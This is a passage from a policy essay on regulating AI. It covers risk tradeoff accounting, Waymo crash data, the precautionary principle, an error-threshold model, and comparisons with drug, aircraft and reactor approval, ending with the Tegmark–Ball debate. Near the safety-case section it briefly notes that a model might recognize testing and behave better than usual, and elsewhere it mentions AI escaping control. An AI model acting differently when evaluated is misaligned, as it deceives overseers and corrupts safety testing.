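The main criticism of this approach comes from Rascoff and Revesz (2002), who point out in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that people who write about risk tradeoffs usually ignore the good side effects of restrictions. For example, American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce the long-term effects of air pollution. Accidental deaths from carbon monoxide poisoning also fell by half between 1970 and 1987, even though growth in the number of people and cars should have doubled them. Rascoff and Revesz also cite a model of a $25 tax on each ton of carbon. The tax would make power companies burn less fuel or cleaner fuel, which would also reduce other pollutants, and that benefit alone would be worth $13 to $14 a ton.

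They attribute the omission to political history. Risk tradeoff analysis became popular in the 1980s and again in the mid-1990s, when American conservatives were trying to reduce regulation, and it kept a bias from those years even after people with other politics took it up. They argue that the courts make this worse, because an industry that challenges a rule has an incentive to look for its harmful side effects but not to mention the helpful ones.

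Graham and Wiener expected more bad side effects than good ones because well-organized groups push for rules that move risks onto people who have no say, while nothing similar pushes officials to create unplanned benefits. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain only transfers and transformations, since a group gains little by swapping one risk to itself for another. A group that wants a rule also has reason to advertise the rule's side benefits, because the people who enjoy them might support it.

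The reply is convincing, but regulators have biases too. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, expect agencies to play up the good side effects of their rules and play down the bad ones. Their example is a Swedish government bill on chemicals that listed its benefits to health, the environment and innovation without considering any new risks. In principle, the two sides now agree that an analysis should include both helpful and harmful side effects. Lofstedt and Schlag note that Wiener himself took this position in 2014, writing with a co-author.

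Other critics, Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner, doubt that many of the tradeoffs are real. They found too little evidence, for example, for the well-known claim that a ban on asbestos would lead to worse brakes and more road deaths. Graham and Wiener answered that the critics had overlooked evidence, including a court's long discussion of the brakes. But Wiener had already conceded in 1998 that some of his examples were "no doubt exaggerated" and that each needed careful study. He noted that workers who clean up toxic waste would face some danger in any other job, so only the extra danger counts. He also thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm. A critic of an AI rule therefore has to show that a side effect is likely and large, not just possible.

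### Adding up the effects

If we include everything that both sides want to count, the rule is:

net effect = target risk removed − countervailing risk + side benefits − lost benefits of use

The last term covers the benefits of the product that people would lose. Suppose a country is considering three measures against chatbots that give bad medical advice. All the figures are invented and show deaths per year.

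| | Ban on medical advice | Human review of urgent cases | Warning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from bad advice prevented | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Deaths from worse sources that people use instead | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Other deaths prevented, because more people see a doctor | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Deaths that good advice would have prevented | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Net deaths prevented | −15 | 60 | 10 |

The ban reduces the target risk the most but causes a net loss of 15 lives. The label does no harm but very little good. This is why Wiener rejects "do no harm" as a rule for regulators. He also thinks it isn't enough for a rule to do more good than harm, since both the label and the human review pass that test, yet the review saves six times as many lives. The regulator should choose the measure with the largest net benefit after subtracting the money and time it takes.

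Each death should appear in only one row. If someone dies because a chatbot is no longer there to send them to a hospital, we can count that death as a lost benefit or a countervailing risk, but not both. Many lost benefits, such as convenience or pleasure, aren't deaths. An analyst can convert them into money or list them separately, but leaving them out means valuing them at zero.

The risk a restriction targets and the risks it creates also need the same standard of evidence. In 2001, officials in England made surgeons use disposable instruments to remove tonsils, because of a theoretical risk that reused instruments could spread the human form of mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease. Lofstedt and Schlag report several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death before officials withdrew the rule, less than a year later. Wiener warns that regulators may increase the total danger if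 they use a cautious, high estimate for the target risk but count a countervailing risk only when they have proof of it. But an agency that demanded proof of safety for every option, including doing nothing, could never act.

Side effects have side effects of their own, so an analyst has to stop tracing them at some point. Wiener recommends continuing until the mistakes that further study would prevent no longer justify the extra work. He admits this is hard to judge, because nobody knows how large an effect is until they have studied it. It makes sense to start with what people would use instead of the restricted product.

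### Whether the cost of a rule can kill

Some opponents of regulation go further and argue that any expensive rule kills people. Richer people live longer on average, partly because they can afford better food and medical care and safer cars. A rule that costs money makes people poorer, so some of them will die sooner. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument, and Ralph Keeney, an expert on decision analysis, estimated how much cost leads to one death. Abdukadirov gives his result as one death for every $17 million to $21 million, if people pay in proportion to their incomes. Rascoff and Revesz give a figure of $14.7 million in 1999 dollars.

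If every $15 million in regulatory costs leads to one death, a rule that costs $300 million a year and prevents 10 deaths also causes 20, for a net loss of 10 lives. In 1992, the White House budget office used this reasoning to hold up limits on more than 600 air contaminants in workplaces. Senator Edward Kennedy called it "Alice in Wonderland economics", and the office backed down.

Rascoff and Revesz find several weaknesses in the argument. Richer people tend to be healthier, but this may be partly because sick people earn less. The effect also depends on who pays, since losing $6 million would hardly harm a billionaire's health. Money that a company spends on safety also becomes somebody's income. If a rule makes power stations buy filters, the people who make filters earn more and, by the same reasoning, live longer.

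Wiener adds that income losses differ from countervailing risks. A cheap rule can have dangerous side effects, as a vaccine can, while an expensive rule may have none. Anything else that lowers incomes, such as a rise in interest rates, should cause deaths in the same way, but few people count those deaths.

The argument also adds little when we already count costs in money. The US Environmental Protection Agency valued preventing one death at about $6 million in 1999 dollars. A rule that costs less than that per death prevented is far below Keeney's $14.7 million, so it passes his test too. Subtracting both the cost and the deaths it causes would count the same loss twice.

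For AI, the argument is weakest against rules that cost only the leading companies, because investors would bear much of the loss. It is stronger against a rule that doubles the price of a service that poor people use to get medical advice, but in that case losing the advice is probably the larger harm, and the table above already includes it.

### Waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars

Driverless cars are one of the few uses of AI with enough data to apply the accounting rule. They sometimes injure people, and many people want them to be much safer than human drivers before they are widely available. Waiting avoids the crashes that driverless cars would have (the target risk), but human drivers would have crashes during the delay (the countervailing risk).

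The best data come from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, which works out to about three crashes instead of 58. The rate for all crashes that injured anyone was 0.67, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent lower. Waymo's cars also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, close to the 92 percent that an earlier Waymo study found over 56.7 million miles.

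Imagine that a government had taken all these cars off the road for one year. In early 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. If human drivers had covered the same miles, the results would have been:

| | Crashes with serious injury or death | All crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless crashes that the pause prevents | 2 | 139 |
| Human crashes that replace them | 44 | 784 |
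| Net effect of the pause | 42 more | 645 more |

The company's own estimate, that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days, comes to nearly the same total.

This assumes that human drivers would cover every mile. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, and a taxi also drives empty between customers, so a private car would cover fewer miles for the same trips. But the pause would reduce serious crashes only if human drivers replaced less than about 5 percent of the miles, and would reduce all crashes with injuries only if they replaced less than 18 percent. A full account would also include the lost rides, which matter most to people who can't drive, and any side benefits, such as more work for taxi drivers.

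The company collected and analyzed these data itself, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the details so that others can check them. Its comparison leaves out freeways. The human average includes drunk drivers, so a sober person in a new car would do better than 0.21. Deaths are still too rare to compare. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate there would be only about three deaths in the distance these cars have driven. The cars' three serious crashes are also a small number, but even if they were lucky and the number to expect was nine, the reduction would still be about 84 percent.

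In *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios. Over 30 years, waiting never saved lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

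An example shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars take over a fifth of the traffic as soon as a government allows them. Human drivers would otherwise kill 8,000 people a year in that traffic.

- If the government allows the cars now, they are 10 percent safer for five years and save 800 lives a year. Experience on the road then makes them 90 percent safer, and they save 7,200 a year for the next five years. The total over the 10 years is 40,000.
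- If the government waits until they are 90 percent safer, and testing alone takes eight years to get there, the cars save 7,200 lives a year for only two years. The total is 14,400.

Waiting leads to 25,600 additional deaths, but only 4,000 of them come from the years when the cars are slightly safer than people. The other 21,600 depend on the assumption that cars improve faster on the road than in testing. If testing alone could make the cars 90 percent safer in five years, waiting would lead to only the 4,000. So someone who wants to wait should argue about how quickly the cars improve, rather than whether 10 percent is safe enough.

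Early release could also backfire. In October 2023, a driverless taxi made by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. If a few early crashes turned the public against all driverless cars, a cautious start might save more lives. Software also carries a risk that human drivers don't, because one faulty update could affect every car in a fleet at once. A 1 percent chance each year of a failure that caused 4,200 serious crashes would offset the 42 crashes that the cars prevent. Such a failure is hardly possible with a few thousand taxis but would be possible with millions of cars.

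The standard of "nearly perfect" has also become harder to define since 2017. Waymo's cars are more than 90 percent safer than human drivers when measured by serious crashes, but the figure is lower for all crashes with injuries. Waymo's record is no evidence about another company's cars, or about its own cars on freeways.

A regulator has options between a long wait and no rules. Requiring companies to report their crashes creates almost no countervailing risk, and the comparison above would be impossible without those reports. A regulator could also let each company expand on the kinds of road where its cars have a good record, and require more testing elsewhere. This would keep most of the benefit of the safer cars without exposing people to untested ones.

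## Uncertain and catastrophic harms, and the precautionary principle

Regulators can judge driverless cars by their crash records, but there is no such record for an AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Regulators who wait for one may not act until the catastrophe has happened, although acting earlier could mean giving up large benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen. The test therefore requires deciding how much evidence a regulator needs before acting, and who has to supply it. Most arguments about this are over the precautionary principle.

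### Three versions of the principle

The precautionary principle grew out of environmental policy in West Germany in the 1970s, when officials wanted to act against acid rain and pollution of the North Sea before scientists had traced every cause. It now has more than 20 definitions, and three of them cover the range.

| | Weak | Strong | Super-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Brent Blackwelder, 2002 |
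| What triggers it | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A risk of significant damage that scientists are unsure about |
| What to do | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures | Prevent the activity |
| Who must prove what | Not stated | Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof | The same, and they must prove that no damage will occur |

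Governments adopted the weak form of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. The strong form comes from 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists who met at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. Blackwelder, president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told the US Congress that governments should stop a risky activity "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

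For a new AI model, the weak form would support cheap measures such as incident reporting while scientists still disagree about the danger. The strong form would make the developer show that the model is acceptably safe. The super-strong form would block nearly every release, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system, or even a kitchen knife, will never cause serious damage.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, although scientists don't agree on how likely this is. They derive the duty from the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined in 1998 to decide whether the principle had that status, and governments still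 disagree. Even if the paper is right, the weak form of the principle requires only cost-effective measures, so lawmakers would still have to work out which measures qualify.

### Sunstein's objection

The best-known critic is Cass Sunstein, an American law professor. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he accepts the weak form as sensible, since governments routinely act without certainty. He rejects the strong form because, he argues, every option, including doing nothing, raises some threat of harm, so the principle forbids them all. A ban on the insecticide DDT protects birds and perhaps people, but in some poor countries it may also increase malaria. Giving up nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown, but it increases air pollution and global warming if power companies burn more coal instead.

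Driverless cars show the same problem. The strong form forbids them until their makers prove they are safe, but it also forbids delaying them, because human drivers crash more often.

Sunstein also explains why so many people think the principle gives clear advice. They consider only some of the risks and apply the principle to those. Dangers that come easily to mind seem larger than others, losses hurt more than missed gains, and many people trust nature more than new technology. Parents who have read about a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, for example, will see the chatbot as the threat and overlook the teenagers it helps.

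The strong form of the precautionary principle, as the Wingspread group wrote it, fails this consistency test. But the objection depends on that version specifying so little that any threat triggers it, with any amount of evidence. Defenders of precaution have mostly responded by being more specific.

### Narrower versions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed a "core" principle that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. As a general rule this would be absurd, since it would keep everyone at home. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

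- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- The bad outcomes are realistic, not just imaginable.

For advanced AI, the first and third conditions are easy to defend. People disagree about the fourth, and the second is harder to defend than it looks. A healthy person might not mind if AI arrived 20 years later, but someone with an incurable disease who hopes AI will speed up the search for a treatment would mind a great deal.

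Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replies to Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Steel holds that any version of the principle has to specify a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy, for example "if a scientifically plausible mechanism leads from an activity to a catastrophe, ban the activity". He applies the rule to its own remedy. If such a mechanism also leads from the ban to a catastrophe, the rule contradicts itself in this case, and we have to change the level of evidence or the remedy. Otherwise, the rule is consistent and gives guidance. Among the remedies that pass this test, Steel prefers the one with the smallest downsides.

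Critics say that if one country banned the development of very powerful AI, a less careful country would build it first. If that is plausible, and a system built there would be just as dangerous, Steel's example rule forbids both developing such AI and banning it in one country alone. The rule might still allow an agreement between the countries.

Hansson argues that critics attack a principle that hardly any government has adopted. In treaties and European law, he points out, precaution is a guideline for handling scientific uncertainty. It lets officials act on evidence that is good but falls short of what a scientist needs before publishing a result. Officials do this when they evacuate a village because a volcano shows signs that it may erupt, and few people would call that unscientific.

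Not every philosopher thinks the principle can be repaired. In 2005 Steve Clarke examined its use against catastrophes from artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and largely agreed with Sunstein. He concluded that versions strong enough to justify serious restrictions lead to contradictory recommendations, and that the consistent versions support only very weak measures. Steel's test is the best answer to Clarke, because it shows that a demanding rule can be consistent in a particular case. But consistency has to be checked case by case, and Clarke is right that no general formula can ensure that a demanding rule is consistent.

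Sunstein himself makes an exception when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. He thinks regulators may then reasonably guard against that outcome, provided they also consider the cost, who bears it and any countervailing risk. This puts him close to Gardiner on AI catastrophe. The remaining questions are whether the danger is credible and how much the precaution would cost.

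### Two errors and a threshold

A regulator can err by restricting something harmless or beneficial, or by permitting something harmful. The precautionary principle is meant to prevent mistaken permissions, while the rival "innovation principle" is meant to prevent mistaken restrictions. European industry groups have promoted the innovation principle since 2013, and ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in its version that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back concrete benefits.

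Signal detection theory, which engineers developed to decide whether a blip on a radar screen was an aircraft, puts both warnings into one formula. Suppose a safety test gives each product a score x. Scores for harmless products follow a bell curve f₀ centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful products follow a curve f₁ of the same shape centered on d. The larger d is, the better the evidence separates harmful products from harmless ones. The regulator also needs three estimates:

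- q, the probability before the test that the product is harmful
- L, what society loses by permitting a harmful product instead of restricting it
- B, what society loses by restricting a harmless product instead of permitting it

After seeing a score of x, the regulator should restrict the product if the expected loss from permitting it is larger:

q × L × f₁(x) > (1 − q) × B × f₀(x).

Now let K = qL / [(1 − q)B], which is the expected cost of mistaken permission divided by the expected cost of mistaken restriction. The condition becomes f₁(x) / f₀(x) > 1/K. For these two bell curves, f₁(x) / f₀(x) equals e to the power (dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms gives the threshold score, above which the regulator should restrict:

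x* = d/2 − (ln K)/d.

Suppose d is 2, the probability of harm is 10 percent, and a mistaken restriction costs $10 billion. The threshold then depends on how bad a mistaken permission would be.

| Loss from mistaken permission (L) | K | Threshold (x*) | Harmless products restricted | Harmful products permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| $900 billion | 10 | −0.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
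| $90 trillion | 1,000 | −2.45 | 99.3% | 0.0004% |

In the first row, the regulator balances the two errors. In the last row, it would restrict almost everything whatever the test showed, so it has no reason to wait for the test. This restrict zone corresponds to the weak precautionary principle. If L were only $90 million, K would be 1/1,000 and the regulator should permit the product without waiting, which corresponds to a modest form of the innovation principle. In the wait zone between these two cases, the evidence can change the decision and further testing is worthwhile.

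The width of the wait zone depends on the quality of the evidence. In the next table, a case falls in the restrict zone if the test would let through fewer than 1 percent of harmless products, and in the permit zone if it would stop fewer than 1 percent of harmful ones.

| Separation (d) | Chance that a harmful product scores higher than a harmless one | Restrict now if K is above | Permit now if K is below |
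|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 775 | 1/775 |
| 1 | 76% | 17 | 1/17 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 3.6 | 1/3.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

When more evidence would be useless, waiting for it is never the best choice, and even a small difference between the expected losses from a ban and from no rules is enough to decide between them. This may help explain why arguments about AI are so polarized. People who trust no research on its dangers have no reason to wait for more of it, so they favor either a ban or no rules at all, depending on which error they fear more.

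Whether AI is dangerous enough to regulate also depends on the restriction, because L and B in the formula differ from one rule to the next. Suppose d is 1 and a model has a 1 percent chance of being harmful. A ban would avoid a loss of $100 billion if the model is harmful and cost $10 billion if it isn't, so K is about 0.1, which is in the wait zone. A reporting rule would avoid only $10 billion of the loss but cost $5 million, so K is about 20 and the regulator should adopt the rule now.

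For catastrophic harms, countervailing risks and irreversibility also matter. A countervailing risk makes restriction less attractive by reducing L and raising B, while irreversibility makes it more attractive. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has an extra drawback, because it gives up the chance to learn more and decide differently. A regulator can usually lift a restriction on a model later, but nobody can recall a model whose files anyone may download.

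Some people refuse to put a finite value on a catastrophe. If L is infinite, K is infinite too, and even a tiny probability of harm justifies a ban. But if a mistaken restriction could also lead to a catastrophe, B is infinite as well and the ratio is undefined, which is Sunstein's objection in mathematical form.

For general-purpose AI, the main difficulty is making the estimates. An assessor can list the ways a medical chatbot might fail, but a model that writes software, answers questions about chemistry and makes telephone calls has an open-ended range of uses, and criminals will find more. One partial remedy is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company may offer a product to a limited number of people for a limited time. This keeps L small while the regulator learns. Sandboxes suit particular applications better than the underlying models, because if a model has a dangerous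 ability, a single user may be enough to cause the damage.

### Why alcohol is a poor comparator for catastrophe

Alcohol is a reasonable comparator for everyday harm to chatbot users, but not for catastrophe. Alcohol deaths come from millions of separate illnesses and accidents, so the harm is bounded and next year's total will be close to this year's. Researchers have measured it for decades. Because the harm recurs, a government can raise a tax, see whether deaths fall, and change the policy if they don't. The United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. An AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity might leave nobody able to correct the policy.

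People can still compare expected deaths, but the answer depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. The table assumes a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people and compares it with the 2.6 million deaths alcohol causes each year.

| Assumed probability of the catastrophe | Expected deaths | Alcohol kills as many in |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | About a day |
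| 0.01% | 800,000 | Under four months |
| 1% | 80 million | 31 years |
| 10% | 800 million | About 300 years |

All these probabilities have defenders, except perhaps the first. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01 percent, while the host said he couldn't see any argument that would get him below 1 percent. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

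The same arithmetic can therefore support both "Alcohol kills more people than AI" and "AI is worse than alcohol", and neither claim tells us much. Ball later wrote that he made up his figure on the spot because he doesn't consider the concept serious. The researchers gave their answers more thought, but these are still opinions about an unprecedented event, and people who expect AI to be powerful may be more likely to work on it.

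The comparison also leaves out how much the restriction would reduce the risk. If a rule lowered the probability of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would save 8 million expected lives, not 80 million. Someone proposing the rule has to defend the size of that reduction, which is even harder to estimate than either probability.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

If the expected number of deaths is all that matters, a large enough catastrophe can justify any restriction, however unlikely the catastrophe is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) illustrated the problem with a story, *Pascal's Mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but you can't give his claim a probability of exactly zero, so he can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

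The problem is worse if we count future generations. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if humanity survives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Someone could demand a ban on a new phone game by claiming that it carries that risk, and an opponent could claim with as much evidence that the ban carries the same risk.

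One reply is to ignore risks below some probability, such as one in a million. This rule is simple but arbitrary, and it can lead to bad decisions. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a government that could remove that risk for a few dollars should do so. A company could also divide one risk into many smaller ones that each fall under the limit.

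Hansson (2004) has a better reply, developed for claims about nanotechnology. When someone points to a mere possibility, he asks whether the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite effect, and whether the feared outcome is just as plausible without the action. The argument about the phone game fails this test immediately, but the argument about powerful AI is harder to dismiss because there are specific accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. There are also specific accounts of how it could prevent one, for example by speeding up vaccine development, and a fair test has to examine both.

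Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic and Steel's requirement of a plausible mechanism serve a similar purpose. Ball gives an example from his own thinking. In early 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he didn't see how the next models would become dangerous. Later that year OpenAI released o1, which could reason through problems step by step, and scores on biology and hacking tests rose sharply. He could now trace a path from the model to a virus in a laboratory and then to an infected person, and in 2025 he supported SB 53, a narrower California law. He says nobody has traced a comparable path to human extinction.

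The last reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. A 1 percent chance is larger than many risks governments routinely regulate, and anyone who calls 1 percent an invention can't assume that the true figure is near zero. A decision to permit something also implies a probability. Suppose that a long delay to advanced AI would cause 8 million deaths by delaying new medicines, but would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 8 billion people. With no useful evidence, the expected deaths are equal when the probability of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent, so someone who opposes the delay is acting as if the probability is lower than that. If the delay would prevent only one in 10 such catastrophes, the break-even probability rises to about 1 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show which estimates opponents and supporters need to argue about.

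### What medicines, aircraft and reactors must show

Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants are better comparisons for advanced AI than sandwich shops are, because a mistake can kill many people before anyone has time to react. A bad sandwich shop can make dozens of people ill, but an inspector can close it the next day. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants all need approval before use, though regulators require different things for each.

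A drug company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and then usually hundreds or thousands more. To sell it in the United States, the company must give the FDA substantial evidence that the medicine works and show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Congress began to require evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, which many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects.

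Tegmark cited thalidomide in the debate as an American disaster. But Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up its approval, and nearly all of the 10,000 or more affected babies were born in other countries. What actually happened supports requiring approval before sale more strongly than his version does.

Test flights alone can't show that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If nothing goes wrong in n hours, we can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so a direct test would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. Instead, engineers test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers also do physical tests,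 such as loading a wing to one and a half times the greatest force it should ever meet.

The calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions. The regulator approved Boeing's 737 Max with software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

The owner of a new nuclear plant has to show that the design can survive a list of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. The owner also estimates the chance of severe damage to the reactor core, for which American regulators use a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. At least five commercial reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one in 4,000 per reactor per year, although it includes old designs that no regulator would approve now.

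AI developers could meet some of these demands:

| Comparator | What it must show | Could an AI developer show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | In trials on people with a given illness, benefits outweigh harms | Often, for one use, such as a medical chatbot; not for every use of a general model |
| Aircraft | Critical parts meet standards, and backups fail independently | Partly, for things like security against theft; safeguards inside a model tend to fail together |
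| Nuclear plant | Named accidents stay under control, and the estimated chance of a meltdown is low | Partly, for named dangers such as help with weapons; no accepted method exists for loss of control |

If a chatbot's training, a filter on questions and a monitor on answers each missed one dangerous request in 100, and they failed independently, only one request in a million would get past all three. But wording that gets past one may well get past the others, because all three may depend on similar models. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a cracked turbine blade, a person who wants a weapon can also look for the weakest safeguard and will try again until something works.

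Small trials are also less reassuring for AI than for drugs. A drug trial can harm only the people in it, but a model that can help make a pandemic virus is dangerous even if only one participant has access to it, and a model might escape human control while still inside the company. A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

The most convincing safety case a developer can make today is that its model can't do the dangerous thing at all. If a model fails at the main steps of making a biological weapon even when experts help it, how it tends to behave and how well its filters work matter much less. This argument weakens as models improve, and it no longer works for the models that most need a safety case.

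AI does differ from the three comparators, but it's unclear whether the difference supports stricter or looser rules for AI. A drug company can't sell a medicine it hasn't shown to be safe, and it would be strange to exempt a product because nobody knows how to test it. But a standard that no developer can meet is a ban, and anyone who proposes one should defend it as a ban.

The test also needs a comparator that points against requiring approval, such as cars. Tegmark lists them among the products that independent experts must approve, which is true in Europe. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests some of them later and can order recalls. Americans accept this for a product involved in around 40,000 deaths a year. But those deaths are spread over many separate crashes, and a recall can fix a defect before it causes more of them. Cars are therefore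 a good comparator for a flawed chatbot but a poor one for a catastrophe.

### Tegmark's case and Ball's reply

Tegmark's organization published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and until the public wants it. In the debate he described regulation closer to the FDA's. The law would list outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and a company would have to convince independent experts that its system won't cause them. The law therefore wouldn't have to define superintelligence. A system that designs DNA would face far more demands than translation software.

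Tegmark's main argument is that societies can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. They began using fire and cars before they added fire codes and seat belts, and this worked because the early accidents were survivable. Nobody proposes selling hydrogen bombs and regulating them only after a nuclear war. He believes that superintelligence is like hydrogen bombs in this respect, while driverless cars and most of today's AI tools can be regulated as cars were. He also points out that a company can't pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits won't make it careful enough.

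Ball agrees about lawsuits. He accepts that liability handles extreme risks badly and that governments may have to do something else about them. But he makes several objections to an FDA for AI:

- Regulators don't ask a planemaker to prove that its plane won't crash. They ask for specific facts about its parts, and nobody yet has an equivalent list for AI.
- AI affects so many jobs and industries that a regulator with power over all of it would soon face pressure to protect them. A rule against catastrophe could turn into a rule against job losses.
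- Researchers have to build at least parts of a system to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, and its monopoly might be dangerous too.
- Approval rules lock in the assumptions of their time. Ball says the FDA's large trials suit diseases that are alike in everyone, and hold back treatments tailored to one patient.

He would rather control the physical steps that a dangerous plan needs, for example by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders. He expects safety standards for AI itself to develop over a decade or more, through experience and lawsuits, and he accepts that superintelligence might come first.

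Each of them has some historical support. In the United States, drug approval and federal aircraft rules both followed deaths, as Ball's account would predict. But Congress required licences for commercial nuclear plants in 1954, before any existed. By then the government had run reactors for more than a decade, so regulators could draw on that experience without waiting for a disaster.

Ball's first objection is a good argument against demanding full safety cases immediately, but it's a reason to work on the list of facts, and he said in the debate that he would welcome tests of this kind. His preference for DNA screening is also reasonable, though screening helps only with dangers that pass through a laboratory and wouldn't stop an AI system that breaks into computers. Tegmark's argument is weakest on the benefits a ban would give up. He assumes that useful tools can keep improving while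 only superintelligence is held back. Ball expects a system that advances many sciences at once to be very useful and not especially dangerous, and he fears a ban would cover it.

Tegmark sees a large L and a small B, which favors restricting superintelligence even if the evidence is poor. Ball sees a smaller q and a larger B, and thinks that trying things out will improve the evidence. Their most important disagreement is about whether people could learn from the first serious failure.

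### Rules on advanced models in late 2026

OpenAI openly supported licensing for the most powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Federal policy then turned against strict rules. The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created no licence, and it expressly rules out using its section on early government access to create a mandatory one. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, explains that developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) adds that the order makes criminal enforcement against AI-enabled cyberattacks a priority.

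Within weeks, officials were controlling releases anyway. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that Anthropic took two new models offline days after launching them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. The government later let Anthropic offer one of them, Mythos 5, to a small group that defends computer networks and infrastructure. OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, but said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

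White House testing of AI models is a kind of approval before release. Companies seeking approval for medicines or aircraft can read the rules they have to meet, but the White House has not published the testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't test whether officials are treating similar models alike.

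Tegmark's claim that AI faces no binding rules is also out of date at the state level. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models. These laws resemble the low-cost measures that the weak precautionary principle supports, and none of them requires FDA-style approval before release. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't make them wait for a regulator's approval. China does require a security assessment and registration before a company opens a chatbot to the public, though much of the assessment concerns political content.

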